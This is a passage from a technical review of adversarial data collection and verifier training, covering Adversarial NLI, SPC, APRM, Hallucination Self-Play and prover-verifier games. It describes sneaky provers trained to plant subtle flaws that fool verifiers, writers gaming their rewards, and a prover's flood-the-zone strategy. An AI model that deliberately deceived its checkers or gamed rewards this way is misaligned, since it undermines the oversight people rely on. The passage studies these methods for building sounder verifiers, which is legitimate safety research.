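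### What a small dose of errors reveals

Two classifiers can fail the same test for different reasons, and retraining can help distinguish those reasons. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) take a classifier that does well on its original test but badly on a set of difficult examples. They train it a little further on some of the difficult examples, then measure it again on both tests. They describe three possible outcomes and observed each in entailment classifiers trained on MNLI.

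| Difficult examples | Original test | Likely explanation | Entailment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed | Unchanged | The original training data had a gap | Conclusions with "and true is true" added |
| Not fixed | Unchanged | The model can't easily learn to handle them | Conclusions with spelling errors |
| Fixed or not | Worse | The new data conflict with the old | Comparisons of quantities |

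For the added tautology, retraining one classifier on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed over 90% of the gap between its two scores. With 100 examples of the quantities, the same classifier closed the whole gap but got worse on ordinary entailment. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned to reason about numbers from so little data. They found that 35% of the conclusions in the set contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those had the label "neutral". A program with three simple rules could score over 80%. As in the drug-trial example, a classifier can learn to associate a word with a label instead of learning the underlying rule.

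When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their three rounds, its score on the same numerical test rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, the largest gain on any test of this kind that they tried. But the three rules also score about 80%, so the gain is weak evidence of better arithmetic. Scores on the tests with added negations and tautologies changed by less than a point.

The method gives developers a quick check after every round of a retraining loop. They hold back some of the fooling steps, retrain on the rest, and compare the verifier's scores on the held-back steps and on an ordinary test. If the score on the ordinary test falls, the verifier may have picked up a cue. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa, using conclusions drawn from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved RoBERTa's score on other altered examples but lowered it on the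 original tests.

The good outcome is harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues' scheme suggests. A classifier can keep its original score and fix the tautologies by ignoring the phrase "and true is true", but it would then fail on "and water is wet". The two scores can't distinguish this from a general fix, so developers also need to test the classifier on steps that contain the same fallacy in different words.

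### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds may be too few. Wallace and colleagues ran 20, the longest controlled test of the loop with human attackers. To make this feasible, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday and an account of yellow fever experiments. Each round took about a day, and workers wrote 550 conclusions per round, divided evenly among the paragraphs.

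Three separate groups of workers did this in parallel. One wrote conclusions without any classifier. Another tried to fool a RoBERTa-large classifier that never changed. The third tried to fool a classifier that started out identical, but that Wallace and colleagues retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. One conclusion that fooled this classifier in round 20 was that Faraday "had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". It did follow from the paragraph, so the classifier had made a completeness error.

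For the final comparison, the team trained a separate RoBERTa model on each group's data. They tested each model on about 980 new conclusions about the same ten paragraphs, which researchers wrote without trying to fool a classifier.

Classifiers trained on ordinary data were the most accurate for the first four rounds, but their accuracy then levelled off, and those trained on adversarial data kept improving and overtook them. After 20 rounds, data written against the updated classifier produced the highest accuracy, 84.4%. That classifier made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. Data written against the fixed classifier gave a result in between, and the differences were statistically significant. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but spending the difference on more ordinary data would probably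 not have closed the gap, because accuracy with that data had already levelled off.

The fooling rate fell over the rounds for the updated classifier but stayed roughly level for the fixed one, so the fall was probably due to retraining and not to workers running out of ideas. The conclusions written against the updated classifier also became syntactically more complex over the rounds, while those of the other two groups did not.

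The data written against the updated RoBERTa also helped ALBERT, another text classifier, though less. ALBERT's accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the data written against RoBERTa. That is 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit was probably specific to the model the data was written to fool.

### What the twenty rounds left unfixed

After about 700 training examples per paragraph, the best RoBERTa classifier was still nearly nine points below individual crowdworkers, who scored 93.2%. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, and rounds of this kind can provably stall.

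Wallace and colleagues found that all three final classifiers scored about the same as the starting classifier on two outside tests. MNLI mismatched contains ordinary entailment examples from kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data. HANS contains conclusions built from the premise's own words, such as "the surgeon resigned" from the premise "the nurse who called the surgeon resigned".

The MNLI result is not very damaging, since RoBERTa was already good at that test and had little room to improve. The HANS result is more worrying. HANS targets the word-overlap shortcut, and training on the data written against the updated classifier did not improve the score, even though overlap was almost useless as a clue in those data. There, 47.3% of the conclusions with very high word overlap were valid, compared with 45.4% of all conclusions. In the ordinary data, the figures were 54.2% and 41.5%.

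One explanation is that the classifier had learned the shortcut from hundreds of thousands of older examples, and a few thousand new ones about ten paragraphs taught it only how to treat those paragraphs. The experiment was deliberately narrow, and the same number of rounds on thousands of passages might transfer better, but we can't assume it would. A verifier that learned to reject the undistributed middle in medical texts might still accept it in legal ones.

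The conclusions alone also still contained clues to the correct label. A classifier that saw only the conclusions scored 69.7% on the adversarial data written against the updated classifier, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. Part of this drop reflects the balance of labels, since always giving the more common label would score about 58% on the ordinary data and 55% on the adversarial data. The conclusion-only classifier beat that baseline by about 17 points on the ordinary data and 15 on the adversarial data.

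A step verifier that relies on such clues isn't checking the inference. A verifier that used only the conclusion would give all four versions of the drug-trial argument the same verdict, although only two are valid.

Some of the 69.7% may come from knowledge of the paragraphs rather than from cues in the wording. There were only ten paragraphs, so a conclusion about Faraday's mother identifies its paragraph, and a classifier could have memorised facts about that paragraph from hundreds of other conclusions. Those facts would be useless on a new argument, which may be one reason why the gains did not carry over to other texts.

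### Is one round too few?

The strongest evidence against adversarial data comes from question answering, where a model finds answers in a passage. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write ordinary questions, questions meant to fool BERT, or questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000, but it had only one round.

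Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. For example, on older questions written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On 12 datasets from other sources, the advantage mostly reversed. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six. One of the exceptions was DROP, which is also an adversarial dataset.

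The workers' choice of questions is a likely reason. Among the held-out questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 in a similar number of ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained only on the successful attacks then had fewer examples of the kinds of questions found elsewhere.

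Training BERT on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to fool it worked better than training it only on the questions that succeeded. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 23.5% after training on the successful questions, 30.3% after training on the random sample, and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. Adding 23,100 older training questions to each set narrowed the gaps, raising the scores to 31.7%, 34.9% and 38.8%. For a step verifier, this suggests keeping some of the invalid steps it correctly rejected, which the loop as usually described would discard.

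Wallace and colleagues reply that one round is too few. Their results partly fit this: on a test that wasn't adversarial, training on ordinary data worked better early on, and training on adversarial data worked better later. But the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data did worse on other texts. Even 20 rounds did not help on those.

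It is also unclear whether the number of rounds made the difference. Attacking a fixed classifier 20 times amounts to one very long round, and the data from that group also beat ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues ended up with hundreds of examples per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about three questions per passage. Thorough coverage of each text may account for much of the gain, and retraining between rounds for a smaller part. Such coverage isn't possible for a verifier that has to check arguments it has never seen.

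### After 2021

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a public platform for running such rounds and used it to start a fourth round of Adversarial NLI. This time the target combined two architectures, to avoid collecting errors peculiar to one. They also ran four rounds on hate speech, using trained analysts because the task was too subtle for crowdworkers. They expected that fooling entailment classifiers would soon require experts too, in this case linguists. In Adversarial NLI, the average time a worker took to produce each verified error had already risen from about 200 seconds in round 1 to 337 seconds on the Wikipedia passages in round 3.

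No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeatedly had people attack a large language model on entailment and then retrained it. In the nearest recent experiment, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote statements to mislead a classifier that judged whether the statements were truthful. The attackers saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each change, much as the crowdworkers had. But the experiment compares the two kinds of attacker, not successive versions of the classifier.

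Researchers now mostly use Adversarial NLI as a fixed test. Williams and colleagues note that the language model GPT-3 did little better than chance on it in 2020. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), the largest models did not exceed 70%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the reasoning model Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% over the three rounds, based on the first 400 items of each task. Smaller models score well below that. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters on round 3. Their macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 out of 100 without examples in the prompt, and the best reached 66.8 with examples.

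These scores show that larger models can correctly classify many of the conclusions that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, without the rounds of retraining that Nie and colleagues had in mind. The scores don't measure how often a determined person could fool the newer models, because workers wrote the test to fool classifiers from 2018 and 2019.

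## Step checkers retrained on errors written by a second model

People are slow at writing invalid steps that fool a step verifier, so several groups use a second model to write them. This model alters a valid step so that the conclusion no longer follows, and it receives a reward if the verifier accepts the altered step.

Valid steps are easy to find, and the labeller can compare each altered step with the original. But every error in the training data is then a variation on a correct argument, and a prover may make other kinds of errors.

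### Attacks on a classifier that reasons over rules

Gaskell and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this design. They attacked classifiers trained on RuleTaker, where a logic solver supplies exact labels. Their main target, RoBERTa-large, answered 99.3% of the original test questions correctly.

The error-writing model can negate the conclusion, delete a sentence, or replace a fact with a rule that yields the same fact. For example, if a text states that Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry, the model might replace "Dave is smart" with "If Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry then Dave is smart". It can delete up to three sentences and replace up to three facts.

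With these edits, the second model fooled the classifier on 28.6% of attempts, compared with 10.4% for edits chosen at random. When it could try 16 versions of each text and keep the best, it succeeded nearly half the time. The classifier tended to accept a conclusion because the same words appeared among a rule's conditions, treating "if Dave is big" as a statement that Dave is big. It also tended to give the same verdict on a long argument after the second model had deleted a fact that the argument needed. At least 80% of the successful attacks also fooled a RoBERTa model of a different size.

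Gaskell and colleagues then trained the classifier further on the original and attacked texts together. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 96.9% on the attacked texts and from 99.3% to 99.7% on the originals. The attacked texts must have included failed attacks as well as successful ones, because the classifier would have started at zero on successful attacks alone. Keeping the failed attacks probably helped, as it did in the question-answering experiment by Kaushik and colleagues.

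The team stopped after that one cycle and did not train a new writer against the improved classifier, so the 96.9% measures how well the classifier handles the old writer's attacks. When reading the classifier's mistakes, the team had also noticed that it was unreliable on rules about "someone" or "anyone", and had trouble telling "if someone is happy then they like John" from "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". None of the three edits could create such a rule, so the writer never exploited this weakness, retraining never targeted it, and the 96.9% does not reflect it.

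### A game between two copies of one model

In SPC, their system for mathematics, Chen and colleagues let the error-writing model rewrite a step in any way, rather than limiting it to a fixed list of edits. That model and the step verifier both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters.

The initial training data for both models comes from PRM800K, a large collection of model-written solution steps with human labels. For the writer, Chen and colleagues used pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. They had GPT-4 explain how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one through one of five error types: faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a misapplied rule or a wrong approach. The writer trained on about 13,000 of these explanations, and the verifier trained on about 21,800 short critiques,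 each ending in a verdict.

In the game, the verifier sees an altered step only if a separate solver can no longer finish the problem correctly from there. If the verifier accepts the step, the writer gets +1 and the verifier −1. If the verifier rejects it, the rewards are reversed. The writer also gets a negative reward for harmless alterations. When Chen and colleagues left these out of the writer's training data, only 12.1% of its alterations stopped the solver, compared with 21.5% before the writer had played the game.

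The main test used 1,700 valid and 1,700 invalid steps from ProcessBench. Twelve language models had made the errors in the invalid steps on their own, and people had labelled them. The verifier's accuracy was 70.8% before the game, 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The first gain is solid evidence that training on altered steps can help a verifier catch natural errors, at least in mathematics. The second gain is small enough to be chance, and on the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the score fell from 70.3% to 69.2%.

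### Why the second round used an older opponent

Chen and colleagues ran a second round with the new writer against the new verifier, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%, erasing most of the first round's gain. The new writer had beaten the new verifier only 13.2% of the time. The researchers suspect the verifier overfitted, and they compare the game to chess, where people learn little from much weaker opponents.

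The same writer won 32.5% of the time against the original verifier. Chen and colleagues therefore used that pairing to generate the second batch of data, then retrained the original verifier on both batches together, which produced the 77.7%.

The fix works, but both batches of data behind SPC's final verifier came from attacks on the original verifier, whereas in the loop described earlier every round attacks the latest one. SPC's second round is evidence that a better writer produces slightly better data, but it did not test whether attacking a retrained verifier brings further gains. The one time Chen and colleagues tried that, the verifier got worse.

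Labelling mistakes could have the same effect as a weak opponent. Suppose that 5% of the steps labelled invalid are really valid and that the verifier correctly accepts all of them. The game counts each of these as a win for the writer. At a win rate of 32.5%, they make up 15% of the wins, but at 13.2% they make up 38%. Much of the verifier's correction would then come from steps it had judged correctly. Chen and colleagues don't report a check of the labels in the failed round, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

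Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, saw a similar collapse outside mathematics. Their verifier checks whether a document supports a claim, a task close to textual entailment. The error-writing model reads a question and some documents and writes an unsupported answer from scratch. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests of this kind, the verifier started at 82.5 out of 100. One round of training against a writer that never changed raised the score to 83.3, and one round against a trained writer raised it to 83.8. A second round against the unchanged writer lowered the score to 73.6, while a second round against a writer trained on the improved verifier raised it to 84.4. The verifier received the same amount of training in both cases, so the difference came from the writer.

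In this system, the writer's reward keeps the opponents matched. The verifier judges each answer ten times. If it catches the error in a share r of those attempts, the writer earns

1 − r if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0.

The model that writes the errors gets a reward of 0.9 for an error that the verifier catches once in ten attempts, but nothing for one that it never catches. This suits training because a verifier that never gives the right verdict on an example has no success to reinforce, and the example may be mislabelled anyway. But a prover could exploit the errors that the verifier never catches every time. If the verifier always accepted the fallacy of the undistributed middle, for example, the error-writing model would get no reward for producing it.

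### A better average and a less sound verifier

Average accuracy gives soundness and completeness errors equal weight. Chen and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately on PRM800K and on DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Both tests have equal numbers of valid and invalid steps.

| Steps judged correctly | Before the game | After round 1 | After round 2 |
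|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, valid steps | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, invalid steps | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, valid steps | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, invalid steps | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, which Chen and colleagues count as progress. But the verifier also accepted more of the invalid steps, 47% compared with 36% before. The test has about 770 invalid steps, so an 11-point change is very unlikely to be chance.

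The first round made the same verifier stricter on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. This may be because the verifier had trained on short solutions, while DeltaBench contains long, exploratory ones. Or the cause may be that DeltaBench marks every error in a solution, including those after an earlier error, while the writer altered only steps that followed a correct beginning. Either way, a team that tracked soundness only on text like its training data would have missed the increased leniency.

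The new verifier is slightly better than the old one as a filter on ordinary output, but worse against a prover that makes repeated attempts. If 30% of a prover's steps are invalid, the invalid share of accepted steps falls from 25% to 23%, because the new verifier accepts many more valid steps. With three independent attempts at an invalid step, the chance that at least one passes rises from 74% to 85%.

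The verifier in *Hallucination Self-Play* largely avoided this trade-off. On RAGTruth, a human-labeled test, the share of unsupported answers it caught rose from 63.1% before self-play to 69.9%, 70.8% and 72.4% over three rounds. The share of its flags that were correct fell only slightly, from 79.6% before self-play to 77.2% at the end. F1, which combines the two measures, rose by 2.8 points in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

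### Rewards and stability in APRM

Juneja and colleagues built APRM, another system for mathematics, from two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Its error-writing model works from published solutions to high-school competition problems. The two models alternate in many short turns of five training updates each, instead of two long rounds.

| Altered step | Verifier's verdict | Writer's reward | Verifier's reward |
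|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Invalid | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Valid | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Valid | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

SPC penalizes its writer equally for an error that the verifier catches and for an alteration that does no damage. APRM doesn't penalize the writer for getting caught, so its reward still favors making real errors even when few of them pass. The penalty for valid steps keeps the writer from earning reward by leaving steps valid, since the verifier will often accept those too. When Yang, Liang and colleagues removed their checks against this, their writer earned the maximum reward by giving correct answers, and none of ten sampled answers contained an error.

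Half of the APRM verifier's training data is steps from the published solutions, and the other half comes from the current writer and its earlier versions.

One problem shows how the writer's errors changed. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, the odd faces double, and after an even roll, the even faces halve. The task is to find the chance that the next roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the writer miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly worked out that the chance is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then averaged the two to get 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9. The later error is much harder to spot because every line of arithmetic is correct.

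Two models that train against each other can also go round in circles, each undoing the other's last change. Juneja and colleagues use two main devices to prevent this. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards each model for keeping its outputs varied. The other is an optimiser with the update rule

z(t+1) = z(t) − η × (2F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))),

where z stands for the parameters of both models, F for the gradient of their losses and η for the learning rate. An ordinary optimiser would use F(z(t)) alone. This one adds the change in the gradient since the last update, and so partly anticipates where the opponent is heading. Juneja and colleagues also give a convergence proof for an idealised version of the game, though they don't claim that training actually finds the equilibrium.

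The system depends heavily on the entropy bonus and the special optimiser. When the verifier guided GPT-OSS-20B through three sets of mathematics problems, the solver's accuracy was 85.2% with both, 80.9% without the entropy bonus, 79.2% without the special optimiser and 78.4% without either. With neither device, the system therefore did worse than its main rival, ReST-MCTS, which trains its verifier on data from a tree search, with no adversary, and averaged 81.3% on the same sets.

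### How large is APRM's gain?

Juneja and colleagues report that APRM improved solvers' accuracy by 3.4 points on average over ReST-MCTS, across five sets of mathematics problems and four solvers. But many of the averages in their results table don't match the individual scores beside them.

| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, recomputed | APRM, printed | APRM, recomputed | Recomputed gain |
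|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The recomputed gain averages 2.3 points. Some of the printed averages might give more weight to the larger problem sets, but this can't explain the Gemma-3-27B row. Its printed averages differ by 12.6 points, while the largest difference on any single problem set is 6.4, and a weighted average of the differences can't exceed the largest one.

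The 72.6 figure also affects one of the paper's arguments. Juneja and colleagues say that verifiers trained on fixed data can become less useful as solvers grow. As evidence, they cite ReST-MCTS scoring 7.6 points below Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, on Gemma-3-27B. With the recomputed averages, ReST-MCTS is about two points ahead.

The results by problem set are more encouraging than the average. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, APRM was about a point behind ReST-MCTS. It led by 3.1 points (the paper gives 5.3) on JEEBench, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and by 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On university science problems, which also mostly involve calculation, it led by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The gains are modest but largest on unfamiliar mathematics, where a verifier that had only memorised its training errors should do worst.

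In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Juneja and colleagues conclude that their verifier "generalizes to new kinds of errors". The benchmark results don't establish that, because they measure how often a solver gets the right answer to new kinds of problems, and a solver can make the same kinds of errors on those problems as on old ones.

### Errors the writer never makes

APRM did miss some unfamiliar errors. Juneja and colleagues found that it repeatedly accepted steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted a step in which GPT-OSS-120B used the alternating series test to decide whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next, but the signs in this sum come in ever longer runs, starting with three minuses, then five pluses, then seven minuses.

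The solver's conclusion is also false. Each run sums to roughly 2 in absolute value, so the total keeps swinging back and forth and the sum diverges. In their comment on the example, Juneja and colleagues call the sum conditionally convergent, which shows that a step can be hard to label even when its flaw is obvious.

In the other example, a solver used Jensen's inequality, a theorem about concave functions, to prove a true inequality, but the function is concave over only part of the relevant range.

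Juneja and colleagues suspect that their error-writing model had trouble producing errors of this type, perhaps because it was too small. The source material probably contributed, since high-school competition solutions rarely use convergence tests and so gave the model few such steps to alter. The labelling program also limits the edit distance between an altered step and the original, by default to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The late version of the die problem differs from the printed original by more than that, so it is unclear how strictly the program applied the limit.

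Every system of this type has some restriction on what its writer can do or be rewarded for.

| System | What the writer can do | An error it is unlikely to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gaskell and colleagues | Choose from three template edits | A misused rule about "someone" |
| SPC | Rewrite one step, starting from five error types | An error from which the solver can recover |
| APRM | Make a small change to a published step | A theorem used outside its conditions |
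| *Hallucination Self-Play* | Write a free answer about a document | A bad inference that keeps the right answer and adds no new names |

The last row follows from how that system confirms errors. A response counts as unsupported if it lacks the correct answer or mentions a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents, so a writer that reversed cause and effect but left the answer in place would get no reward.

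Even when the writer can produce an error, it may do so too rarely to matter. SPC's verifier trained on about 6,400 samples in the first round, so a fallacy that makes up one in a thousand of them would appear about six times. The reward doesn't encourage rare fallacies, because the writer earns +1 for any error that passes and can keep using whatever works. APRM's entropy bonus encourages varied text, but the writer can also earn it by rewording the same fallacy.

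A drop in the fooling rate may therefore mean only that the writer has run out of errors it can produce. This is a serious concern outside mathematics. For example, a report might say that a drug worked in a trial of adults under 65 and conclude that it will work for a patient of 90. A writer that alters names, numbers and quantifiers might never produce this step, because the error lies in a condition that the step doesn't mention rather than in its wording.

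A stronger writer may help. Juneja and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-2-13B in each role and found that the larger model helped more as the writer than as the verifier. They think the larger writer exposed the verifier to a wider range of errors. However, the two models differ in generation as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It also doesn't show whether the larger writer produced any of the missing errors.

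### Edited steps and a prover's own mistakes

An error-writing model might not be enough even if it covered every error a prover makes, according to an experiment by Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small language models on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced some correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then measured how often a model noticed an error in a partial solution, using both injected errors and errors made by a model trained only on correct solutions.

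The models detected most of the injected errors but, with one exception, few of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 detected 94% of injected errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 detected 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. The exception was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which detected 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones.

Missing error types can't explain the results on multiplication. For each of 100 natural errors per model, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 injected errors at the same point in the solution. For every model, at least 95% of the natural errors matched one of these injected errors digit for digit. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that injected ones don't. A model makes errors where it judges the wrong step to be correct, whereas the injector places errors at random, where the model may detect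 them easily.

This result applies only partly to step verifiers. Wu and colleagues studied models that correct themselves, and a model that writes a wrong step may well accept it on rereading. A separate verifier doesn't have to share that weakness, though it may if it was built from the same base model as the prover. Their injector was also a fixed program, whereas a writer rewarded for fooling the verifier is pushed to put errors where the verifier is likely to miss them. SPC's gain on ProcessBench shows that such training can transfer to natural errors, but its greater leniency on DeltaBench shows that the transfer can fail when the reasoning looks different.

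Natural errors aren't a perfect standard either, because someone has to find them before they can go into a test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares two sets of faulty programs written by language models. In one set, contractors had inserted the bugs. In the other, the models had made the mistakes and a human rater had already noticed them. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, but they weren't typical of the mistakes models make. A test built from errors people have noticed will underrepresent the ones they overlook, where a verifier would be most useful.

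One response is to draw errors from several sources. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, includes errors that specialists wrote or revised by hand, intended to cover possibilities that adversarial training misses. Another response is to test the verifier on the current prover's output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of models trained against automatic verifiers, recommends this because a verifier's errors change as the prover improves. A prover also has more freedom than an error-writing model, which changes a single step in an existing solution. The prover can choose the whole line of argument and lead up to a bad step over several good ones.

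## Prover-verifier games with a helpful and a sneaky role

Prover-verifier games train the prover itself to write convincing wrong solutions from scratch. The experiments cover toy problems, grade-school mathematics and computer programs, and in all of them the verifier judges a whole claim or solution rather than its individual steps. SPC, described in the previous section, uses a similar game over single steps.

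### Why the verifier should move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly. The prover, a more powerful model, earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong. Both therefore gain from good evidence when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can earn reward only by misleading the verifier. The goal is a verifier that some prover can convince of every correct yes and that no prover can convince of an incorrect one.

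Whether the game leads there depends on who commits to a strategy first. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response.

Suppose the prover leads and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover sends honest evidence, the verifier learns to answer "no" when the evidence is missing, so the prover loses every case in which the true answer is no. Its loss in those cases grows without limit as the verifier becomes more confident. If the prover sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can only guess, so p is 0.5 and the loss is one bit. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation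 tactic.

If the verifier leads, the prover will exploit any false claim that the verifier would accept, so the verifier does best with a rule that accepts none. Anil and colleagues prove that in this order, reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol, as long as the players are capable of one. The verifier must also commit to its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it can choose the right answer to that question without learning to check the prover's claims.

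If both players commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover therefore gains nothing by sending useful ones.

The retraining loop only partly matches the verifier-first game. Each new attacker responds to the current verifier, as a follower should. But a leader would choose its rule by anticipating every possible attack, while a retrained verifier learns only from past attacks.

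### Two toy tasks

In the first experiment, the prover sees a bit and argues that it is 1. It can send the message "1" only when this is true, and it can always send one of several messages that carry no information. The sound rule for the verifier is to say yes only to the message "1". In the second experiment, a ten-by-ten image contains a red or blue plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only parts of the image, and the prover's message suggests where to look.

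High accuracy during training would prove little, because the verifier may have learned a "tell", a habit in the prover's messages that accompanies false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by using an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. On the first task, the verifier withstood both attacks. On the second, it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the direct search. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored zero throughout.

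The results tables label these scores "precision", but the captions use "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The zeros only make sense as specificity, because a verifier that accepts every claim still has a precision of 50% on balanced data.

Computing a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two models in alternation with an ordinary optimiser and relied on the frozen tests to check the result. On the first task, they updated the verifier five times for every prover update, which helps prevent the verifier from ignoring the messages early on. On the image task, they first trained the prover to answer the question itself, to about 80% accuracy, so that its early messages would carry some information. Training it to convergence before the game made the results worse. They also gave the prover more updates once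 the verifier was doing well.

They consider these measures helpful but not essential. Even so, the verifier's performance on the image task fluctuated throughout training. The published scores come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that scored best on the frozen tests themselves. The 0.99 thus shows that training can reach a nearly sound rule, but not how often it does.

### One prover with two prompts

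In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to grade-school mathematics. The prover writes a full solution to a word problem, and the verifier scores the solution as a whole. Both models are from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier is usually much smaller. The labels come from an answer key.

The prover is one model with two prompts. The helpful prompt is an instruction to give a detailed explanation and an answer. The sneaky prompt adds an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. During training, the system picks a role at random for each problem.

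Each round starts with the verifier. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem x, one correct and one wrong, and its loss for a pair is

−log σ( V(x, correct) − V(x, wrong) ),

plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. V is the verifier's score, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two solutions score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the correct one scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13. Since the loss only compares solutions, there is no fixed score at which the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues mostly count an attack as successful when its wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

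The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. A solution fits its role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The team tried three reward functions.

| Solution | Main reward | Correctness-gated reward | Goodharting reward |
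|---|---|---|---|
| Fits its role, scores above average | V′ | V | V |
| Doesn't fit, scores above average | −V′ | −2 | V |
| Fits its role, scores below average | −1 | V | V |
| Doesn't fit, scores below average | −1 | −2 | V |

Under the main reward, an unconvincing wrong solution earns the sneaky prover no more than an unconvincing correct one. Under the correctness-gated reward, the verifier's score counts only if the solution fits the prover's role, which means correct for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one. The third reward depends on neither role nor correctness, and is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

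Both models start the next round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes. The data mixes solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. The amount of training stays the same, so a later verifier can't be better merely because it trained for longer. New solutions replace some of the old ones, whereas the dataset keeps growing in the loop described at the start.

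### What the theorem assumes

By Theorem 1 of the paper, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to a verifier-first equilibrium. The main idea of the proof is that if the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by writing that solution, and the verifier would then have a loss that a perfect verifier avoids.

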